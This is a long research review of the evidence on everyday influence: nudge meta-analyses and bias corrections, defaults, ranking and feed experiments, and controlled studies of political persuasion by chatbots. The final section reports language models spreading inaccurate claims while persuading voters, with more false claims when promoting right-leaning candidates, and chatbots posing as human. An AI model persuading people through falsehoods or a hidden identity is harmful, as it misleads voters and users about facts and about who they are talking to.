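In their meta-analysis *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled results from more than 200 studies, with over two million participants, to estimate the average effect of nudges of every kind. They reported an average of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire. They also found that small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Assuming moderate bias lowered the average to 0.31, and assuming severe bias lowered it to 0.08. They saw only partial support for severe bias and kept the average unadjusted for bias as their main result.

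Two letters to the same journal in July 2022 disagreed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) fitted many models of how bias might have distorted the literature and gave most weight to those that predicted the data best. The corrected average effect was 0.04. The estimate was zero for nudges that only supply information and 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, for nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. It put more emphasis on the spread of effects, which was so wide that an average is a poor guide to how well the next nudge will work.

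The data in Maier and colleagues' letter fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a small positive one, so the letter does not show that nudges fail, despite its title. A small average effect can also matter a good deal. At the nudge units, a rise of 1.4 percentage points from a base of 17.2% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.04, the same as the corrected average in the letter. The match may be partly luck, since the plausible range in the letter ran from 0 to 0.14 and the two samples contain different kinds of nudge. But it means that an effect too small to distinguish from zero in a meta-analysis can be detected reliably in trials on 23 million people.

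In an earlier Data Colada post, *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) rejected averaging nudge effects at all. Mertens and colleagues had found the largest average effect for nudges about food. These included a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section (*d* = −0.24) and a cafeteria that served pasta portions 50% larger (*d* = 3.08). The pasta study's researcher replied that it had not involved a nudge. Simmons and colleagues argued that the mean of such results predicts nothing, with or without a correction for bias. They also found a true average of zero implausible, because defaults clearly change behaviour and other nudges would have to backfire badly enough to cancel them out.

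In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues conceded that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title, but they defended the average as a starting point for judging any single result. One study in the data, of 20 teenagers, reported that bedtime text messages had a very large effect on sleep (*d* = 1.18). Taking the results of similar nudges into account lowers the estimate to 0.07. They also calculated that 21.5% of nudges in academic studies have true effects above 0.3, so even by their estimate a minority work fairly well.

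In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* pointed out that 91% of the effects in the data are positive. The models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero has almost as many negative effects as positive ones, so these models imply that many studies with negative effects went unpublished. The data are equally consistent with a pattern in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and a few do a lot. A method without the bell-curve assumption gives an average of 0.37 for the positive effects alone.

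This is a fair criticism of the near-zero averages, but 0.37 can't replace them because it averages only the positive effects, so it has to be positive. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, averages 0.4.

Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, argue that p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until the result counts as significant, can reduce the bias from selective publication. Selective publication alone lets through mainly large estimates. When researchers push a modest estimate just over the significance threshold, journals publish that too, which lowers the average. They calculate that this may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data. Their calculation also assumes a bell curve, so it's open to the same objection.

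The estimated effects in other collections of studies have mostly shrunk in the same way. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 269 meta-analyses covering nudges, incentives and other methods. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, re-analysed 144 estimates from attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, looked at 37 trials in which people were told how they compared with others. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges with about 30 million participants.

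| Evidence | Average effect (*d* or similar) | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges of all kinds (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 14 meta-analyses of nudges (*Emotion Beyond Bias*) | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.00, depending on the method |
| Behaviour change in general (Kaiser and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Greener behaviour without payment (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
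| Comparison with other people (Bartoš and Schimmack) | 0.17 | −0.01 |

The corrections for bias can be too large. The zero in the climate study depends almost entirely on one kind of model, which treats larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. Small studies sometimes have larger effects for other reasons, such as more careful delivery. When Hardaker and colleagues left such models out, the average was 0.06 and the evidence favoured neither zero nor a real effect. The nudge units' figure is the best single estimate available for a letter or an email. It doesn't depend on any of these models, because no results were missing.

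### Defaults and retirement saving

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques that Mertens and colleagues compared (*d* = 0.62). Szaszi and colleagues expected little from most nudges but named defaults as an exception. In the best-known example, organ donation, the share of people registered as donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that presume consent than in those that ask people to sign up. Those countries differ in other ways too, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Defaults can also have little effect. In an experiment that Simonsohn and colleagues describe, 39% of economists paid to offset the carbon from a conference trip when they had to opt in, and 44% did when they had to opt out.

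Retirement saving shows what happens to a strong default over time. Many US employers automatically enrol new staff in a 401(k), a retirement account funded by a share of each pay cheque, and some raise that share every year unless the employee objects. In one early study, making the yearly increases the default raised the proportion of employees who accepted them from about 25% to about 85%.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked savings for longer than early research had. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from the first year on the job, as early studies had done, suggested that the policies raised saving by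 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Choi and colleagues trace the difference to four causes:

- Employees without a default to push them raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap.
- Many people refused the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted the increase on the first date and 29% on the third.
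- Many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who changed jobs took out 42% of their balances in cash.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. In a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees accepted the increases. At that rate, the effect in the firms with automatic increases would be about 1% of income, still well below the early projections.

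The default did change behaviour, but it made people richer by much less than the initial acceptance rate suggested. The effect of steered advice could shrink in the same way when people revisit a decision. Someone whom an assistant steers into an expensive phone contract may switch when it ends, and someone who chose a cheap contract without help may later end up on a worse one. The effect would not shrink this way for a one-off purchase such as the kettle, because people don't revisit the decision.

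### Home energy reports

Most nudges in these trials were single messages, whereas home energy reports are regular letters that compare a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours. In a field experiment with more than 600,000 US households, which Mertens and colleagues cite, the letters cut energy use by an average of 2%. A price rise of 11 to 20% would have had about the same short-term effect.

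This result can be consistent with the corrected average of about zero for telling people how they compare with others, because energy use varies so much between households that a 2% cut is a tiny standardised effect. If the standard deviation were two-thirds of the average, the effect would be *d* = 0.03. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs at least 40,100 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Most trials in the literature are far too small to distinguish it from zero, although a 2% cut across millions of homes saves a lot of electricity. AI steering of the same strength would be just as hard to detect in an experiment with a few hundred users.

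According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the effect fades by only 10 to 20% a year once the letters stop, possibly because some recipients have formed new habits. At that rate, 98 to 99% of the effect would remain after a month, compared with the 40% assumed in the earlier example of daily pushes, and between a third and three-fifths would remain after five years. This is the closest figure in the nudge literature to the retention rate needed to argue that small effects accumulate. However, it describes people who had already received a series of letters, and the effect of a single letter may fade much faster.

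In the synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, nudges had larger average effects on food choices (*d* = 0.33) and environmental behaviour (0.45) than on health (0.17, with a margin of error that included zero). *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that this is because people often make a food or environmental choice once, but have to keep up exercise or medication every day. The differences between the topics were not statistically reliable, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it holds, an AI assistant could influence a single purchase more easily than a daily habit.

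### From letters to conversations

The nudge units sent fixed texts, whereas an AI assistant can ask what someone needs, answer an objection and return to the subject the next week. Some evidence suggests that this interaction matters. The medium of a nudge helped to explain the gap between the effects reported in journals and those found by the nudge units. The very large effects in the banana study came from a person talking to shoppers, though that study was too flawed to rely on. In a properly controlled experiment, Salvi and colleagues found a 38.8-point rise in sponsored book choices, nearly 28 times the nudge units' average effect. If an assistant fills the shopping basket itself, its choice works as a default.

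Nudge effects were about six times smaller in government trials than in journal articles, mostly because small trials were published only when luck had inflated their results. A large AI experiment with a clear effect does not depend on that kind of luck, so dividing its result by six would be a mistake. The effect could still be smaller for decisions in ordinary life than for tasks set by researchers, but the nudge trials don't measure that difference separately.

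DellaVigna and Linos regard the average effect of 1.4 percentage points as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do. The nudge units could rarely change defaults. The average also includes every version of a nudge, though an agency can keep only the best version and build on what worked in later designs. A company that wants to sell more kettles can do all of this, and faster. The average is therefore a better guide to steering that nobody designed, such as a tendency to favour famous brands, than to a sales message that a company has tested and refined.

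Steering also has a different aim from the units' nudges, which mostly encouraged people to do things they already had some reason to do, like getting a vaccine or claiming a benefit. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which a nudge's effect depended on whether the person already wanted the option. That should make it hard to steer a traveller towards a flight at twice the price, but easier to steer someone who has no firm view about kettles. In the same research, telling people about the nudge made no difference. If the same is true of AI advice, disclosure will do little to protect users. It would also weaken the claim that everyday steering is dangerous because people don't notice it, since it would influence them about as much if they did.

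Nudge trials are clearly stronger than most AI experiments in what they measure. They record whether people in ordinary life paid a bill or got a vaccine, sometimes months after the letter arrived. The shoppers in Zac and Gal's experiment, by contrast, spent €15 of the researchers' money in a single session. Such an experiment can detect a change in what people buy, but it would miss later changes like the catching up, opting out and cashing in that removed most of the projected gain in retirement savings.

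## Experiments on recommender systems, news feeds and search rankings

Software influenced everyday choices on a large scale long before AI assistants did. A recommender system selects and ranks what a user sees, such as hotels on a travel site, products in an online shop or posts in a news feed. Like an assistant, it determines what people see first, and they usually can't tell why, though it does not hold a conversation. Researchers have tested such systems on working platforms, sometimes for months, and have measured purchases and political attitudes.

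### Hotels in random order

Hotels at the top of a travel site's list get more bookings, but perhaps only because the site puts the most suitable hotels there. To isolate the effect of position, *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used records of an Expedia experiment in which some travellers saw hotels in random order. The records cover 166,036 searches over eight months, and 31% of the lists were in random order.

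In the randomly ordered lists, the click rate was 6.2 percentage points higher for hotels in the first five places than for hotels below the twentieth, although the hotels at the top were no better on average. Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it.

Moving a hotel up ten places raised its chance of being booked by about 0.12 percentage points on average. Any one hotel on the list had only about a 0.3% chance of being booked, so the relative increase was around 40%. The relative figure is more reliable because Expedia left out searches without a click and over-sampled those that ended in a booking.

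People might click on the top hotels because they expect them to be better, or because looking further down takes effort. Expedia often puts an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in certain places in the list, which pushes the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked less often on hotels pushed down this way, so Ursu concludes that effort is the cause. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average cost of looking one place further down at $1.92, compared with $2.64 in the original dissertation.

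Ursu also calculated that a ranking by estimated value to travellers would make them better off by an average of $28.69, about a fifth of the price of a booking, and raise Expedia's revenue by as much as 4.6%. Because Expedia's existing ranking was worse for both travellers and the company, it looks more like the result of an imperfect algorithm than like steering.

### Ratings that change what people like and pay

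A displayed rating can affect people's judgment of a product as well as their attention. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed 206 people an episode of a situation comedy they had not seen. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give the episode 4.5 stars out of five, and told others that the prediction was 1.5 stars. Both predictions were made up. The first group gave the episode an average of 3.48 stars and the second group 2.78, a large difference by the standards of psychology (*d* = 0.71).

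This is an example of *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have been given and adjust too little. The fake prediction had about the same effect when viewers saw it after the episode, so it did not work by changing their experience of watching. The effect also depended on trust in the system. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but in further experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, ratings moved in proportion to the distortion.

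The same team then tested whether ratings affect what people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, students saw star ratings for songs and named the price they would pay for each. The ratings were randomly assigned, but students believed they were predictions of their own taste. Each extra star raised the price by 10 to 15%, according to the Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers worked. Ratings still had an effect when students had to listen to part of the song first. The experiments were again small, with 169 students across all three, according to the researchers' summary reposted by Low (2018).

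None of this measures whether people were worse off. Someone who pays an extra 15 cents for a song because of its high rating may lose nothing if the rating makes them enjoy it more, but has overpaid if it only changes the number they report. Honest ratings can also hurt some buyers. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) models two products and two groups of buyers with different tastes. In this model, an average rating that favours one product can draw people away from the one that suits them, and showing each group only the ratings from people with similar tastes makes buyers better off.

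### Rankings that serve the seller

The loss is easier to estimate when researchers know what a ranking is designed to achieve. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a telecommunications company that rents films through customers' televisions. In a half-year experiment with more than 600,000 households, the company randomised the price and screen position of each recommended film. Higher prices put people off less when the film was on the left, where they look first, and a company can exploit this by choosing which films to put there.

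Zhang and colleagues used the results to simulate different recommender systems. The profit-maximising system gave customers 8.44% less *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay, than the system that was best for them. For some sets of films the loss reached 28.7%. However, customers did no worse under the profit-maximising system than under several systems in common use, so a large part of the shortfall could exist without any intent to exploit them. Customers in the real market also showed habituation. Their tolerance for higher prices on the left of the screen shrank over time, apparently as they learned to tell which prominent films were good.

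Amazon sells its own brands alongside competitors' products, which gives it a motive to favour its own. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon's brands rank above similar products. They get 30 to 60% of the extra prominence that sponsored products get.

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) studied how this affects buyers by recruiting frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension. The extension hid Amazon's brands from a randomly chosen third of them. The 1,579 people who completed the shopping tasks picked products such as batteries and socks, with a one-in-three chance of receiving one of their choices. Those who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews.

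The researchers then fitted a model of demand to these choices. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than similar products. Moving them down six places would reduce consumer surplus by 0.3%, or about one cent per search, because some customers prefer these brands and would have to look further to find them. Removing the brands altogether would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search.

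These losses come from the model, which covers only the short run. It leaves out rival sellers who give up and the new products they might have introduced. Amazon may also have been favouring its own products less than usual during the study. Farronato and colleagues recruited their shoppers between June and October 2023, and MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* reports research in which Amazon's products began to disappear from its search results that year, as regulators were investigating the company. (Fradkin joined Amazon after the analysis was complete.) Even so, the study gives reason not to treat evidence of a tilt as evidence of harm.

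### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments on political feeds came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual feed, in which an algorithm picks and orders the posts, with one that showed the newest posts first.

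Guess and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on the platforms when their algorithmic feeds were replaced with chronological ones. Users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. However, the researchers detected no effect on political polarisation or other key attitudes.

A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the amount of content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of attitude, including hostility towards the other party, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims, changed detectably. A third experiment removed reshared posts. This did not change political attitudes either, according to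 the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

These are strong results because the samples were large and the changes to the feeds were substantial. They suggest that a platform cannot undo polarisation in three months by changing its feed, but they provide much less evidence about whether the feed helped to cause it. Both groups had already used the algorithm for years, so the experiments face the difficulty Rose described of studying a cause to which everyone has already been exposed.

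Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a response in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its standard algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group did not have a normal feed throughout. Algorithms can also influence people by rewarding certain kinds of post, which changes what everyone writes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that an experiment that changes only some users' feeds cannot measure this effect.

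### Experiments on X that found an effect

X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one or the other for about seven weeks, without involving the company (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed. The experiment therefore tested both turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it and turning it on for people who were not.

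Turning the algorithmic feed on moved opinions to the right, while turning it off changed no political attitude, as in the Meta experiments. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic one thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. The share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 points higher among those who switched. Turning the feed on or off didn't affect which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

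Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some people who saw these posts began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, after the experiment, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not remove those accounts, which could explain why turning it off had no effect.

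If this explanation is right, the influence lasts even when people forget every post, because the first weeks of exposure change what they see afterwards. An AI assistant could have a similar effect in everyday use by persuading someone to subscribe to a service or save a preferred brand. This resembles the earlier example in which part of each push never fades, and it is a more plausible way for influence to accumulate than memory alone.

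The asymmetry might also arise because people who had turned down the default feed react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education but could not rule out differences in personality. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and the effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The null result for turning the algorithm off comes from about 3,760 people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain it.

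Another experiment on X changed hostility between the parties, which neither Meta's experiments nor the feed switch had done. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and a browser tool moved them up or down in the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

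Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change, which probably explains much of the difference. They altered only the kind of post most likely to affect the feelings they measured. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed reduced uncivil language but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these effects could have offset each other. The Piccardi experiment lasted ten days, so it cannot show whether its effect would persist.

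### Search results and undecided voters

Search engines are a closer comparison with AI assistants than feeds are, because people come to them with a question. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine. For some participants, it ranked pages favourable to one candidate at the top. The paper reports that a biased ranking could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without their noticing the bias.

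The 20% is a relative figure. If 50 people out of 100 favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, that is a 20% shift, although only ten people have changed sides. The conditions also made a large effect more likely. Many of the American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election whom they knew almost nothing about, and they had no other source of information before stating a preference a few minutes later.

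It is also unclear whether the order of search results itself changes people's minds. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild views on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied only the order. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whichever side came first. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view expressed in most of the pages they read. A search engine could still influence people's views by leaving one side out, as could an assistant that answers with a single summary.

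The boldest claims go far beyond what the experiments showed. Epstein later told the US Senate that Google's search results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, which Google rejected. The estimate combined laboratory effects with a measure of bias in search results collected from 95 people. It was not based on any observed change in how people voted.

A 2017 follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested whether warnings reduce the effect of a biased ranking. The ranking shifted preferences by 39% without a warning, 22.1% with a warning about bias, and 13.8% with a more detailed warning. Unlike the research in which disclosure made no difference to nudges, these results support the idea that influence is stronger when people do not notice it. But more than a third of the effect remained even with the detailed warning.

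### Tiny effects and very large counts

The Facebook voting trial, mentioned earlier for its effects on friends, is the best-known case of a tiny political effect per person adding up to a large total. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw no reminder, and the reminder without pictures had no detectable effect.

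Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through friends. The effect on election results depends on which candidates received those votes, which the estimate doesn't show. If they split 52 to 48, they changed the overall margin by only 13,600. Spread evenly over 435 congressional districts, all 340,000 would come to fewer than 800 each. The total is also imprecise, because the 0.39 points could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 within the margin of error. Most people would also count higher turnout as a benefit.

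The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has warned that a platform could show such a voting reminder only to supporters of the party it prefers. All the extra votes would then go to that party, and nobody who received the reminder would see anything wrong with it.

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment attracted far more criticism for an even smaller effect. For a week in 2012, the company kept some cheerful or gloomy posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users who did not know they were in an experiment. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found that people with fewer cheerful posts in their feeds used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was *d* = 0.02 and the smallest was 0.001. The researchers argued that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands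 of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

That result is a count of words, and nobody measured how the users felt. Someone may leave out a joke because friends are posting bad news, without being any sadder. The average change was tiny, but a few people with depression could still have had a much worse week. The total is a poor guide to harm without an estimate of the loss per person.

### Whether everyday behaviour moves more than political views

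These experiments don't establish that algorithms change everyday behaviour more easily than political views, because they measured very different outcomes. Random positions and invented ratings changed what people clicked on and what they would pay, while three months of a different feed left political attitudes almost unchanged. But clicking on an unfamiliar hotel takes a second and commits nobody to anything, whereas loyalty to a party may have lasted for decades. A closer match for party loyalty would be attachment to a favourite brand, which none of the commercial experiments tried to change.

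The X experiment allows a fairer comparison because it measured several outcomes in the same people. Each figure is the effect, in standard deviations, of turning the algorithm on.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Following conservative activists | 0.18 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 |
| Opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 |
| Party identity and hostility to the other party | 0.00 |

Behaviour changed slightly more than opinions did, but the gap is well within the margin of error, and following an activist is itself political behaviour. The clear contrast is between current opinions and long-held identities. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks of an experiment. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political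 opinions to the right* that the effects on opinions were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after only seven weeks. In standardised terms, these effects were about three times as large as the nudge units' average effect on everyday behaviour.

How firmly people already hold a view seems to matter more than whether the subject is political. Undecided voters researching unfamiliar candidates were easy to influence, much like travellers choosing between unfamiliar hotels. This gives the claim some support in practice, because people have settled views about most presidential candidates but not about most kettles and hotels. The support is weaker for local elections and ballot measures, which many voters know little about.

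Larger effects on purchases than on political opinions would not show that commercial steering does more harm. The commercial studies that estimated consumers' losses found a loss of 8.44% of consumer surplus for the films and none from Amazon's favouritism, though a chatbot that promotes a product may do more damage than a ranked list. There is no comparable estimate for politics. The harm to a country when opinions on a war move by 0.12 standard deviations depends on whether the new opinions are better or worse than the old ones, which an experiment on feeds cannot determine.

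## Controlled experiments on political persuasion by AI

Feeds and search rankings influence political opinion by determining which messages people see. A conversational AI can make the argument itself, ask people what they think and answer their objections. Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to hold such conversations and measured the effects on their opinions, stated votes and, in a few experiments, actions.

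### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on UK adults with a combined sample of 76,977. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, from housing to public-sector pay. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, talked by text with a model instructed to persuade them toward one side, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

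The leading commercial models shifted opinions by roughly 8 to 12 points. Of the four in the last experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them least, by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version shifted them most, by 11.8. Someone who moves ten points, from 20 to 30, still opposes the policy, so a ten-point shift doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Most of this effect does not depend on conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, a gain of about three points, so the message alone must have moved people by about seven points.

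Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. This result is reassuring about campaigns that buy voter data, but less so about an assistant that has talked with someone for months and knows far more about them than a short profile contains.

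A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size, differed by about three points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers, where no AI company's safeguards apply.

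### Facts, and how many of them are wrong

Each model followed one of eight prompts. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's own moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that involves listening at length and trading personal experiences. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

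Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

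The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

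A shift in opinion is therefore a poor measure of harm. Someone who changes their mind after hearing ten accurate facts about housing policy counts the same in the average as someone whose new opinion depends on three invented statistics, even though the first person may be better off for it and the second is not.

### Voters in the US, Canada and Poland

Most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about any given policy, so their choice of candidate is harder to change. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change it in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about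 four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

The effects were much larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 national elections, in which models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift.

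Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In an AFP report, The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the US. Rand added that a stated intention is not the same as an actual vote.

The experiments do not show why the gap between countries exists, but the gap is consistent with the research on feeds and search engines, in which firmly held views hardly changed. Nearly all Americans had already formed an impression of Trump by 2024, whereas many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought about the legal status of psychedelics.

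In all three countries, models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models promoting left-leaning ones. Nobody had asked for this imbalance, and the models had been told to stick to facts. Rand thinks the models reproduce a difference in accuracy between right-leaning and left-leaning material online.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing how much ordinary campaign material persuades the same people in the same setting. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to videos, including real campaign advertisements. Across 10,417 participants, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos.

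A year later, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the chatbots more persuasive than political advertising. Conversations raised support for charging illegal immigrants the lower tuition fees that state residents pay by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots persuaded 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement. The estimate comes from the earlier experiments and is adjusted for differences between the samples. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

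Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to more capable models, but the conversations changed too. In the 2025 study, the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, and their prompts drew on training materials for canvassers. In the main 2026 comparison, they wrote 614 words, and their prompts were simpler or told them to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that canvassing techniques work poorly for AI and that making more claims persuades more people, so some of the improvement may come from better prompts and longer answers. The instruction to use facts did not help every model, though, and it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

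The 2025 study also offers evidence on whether influence works better when it is hidden. In one experiment, half of the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and half posed as human, and the effects were almost identical. Waldron notes that everyone in the studies by Lin and Hackenburg knew they were talking to an AI. Knowing this did not protect them, although an "AI" label gives people less information than a disclosure of who paid for the conversation and why.

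### AI against expert persuaders

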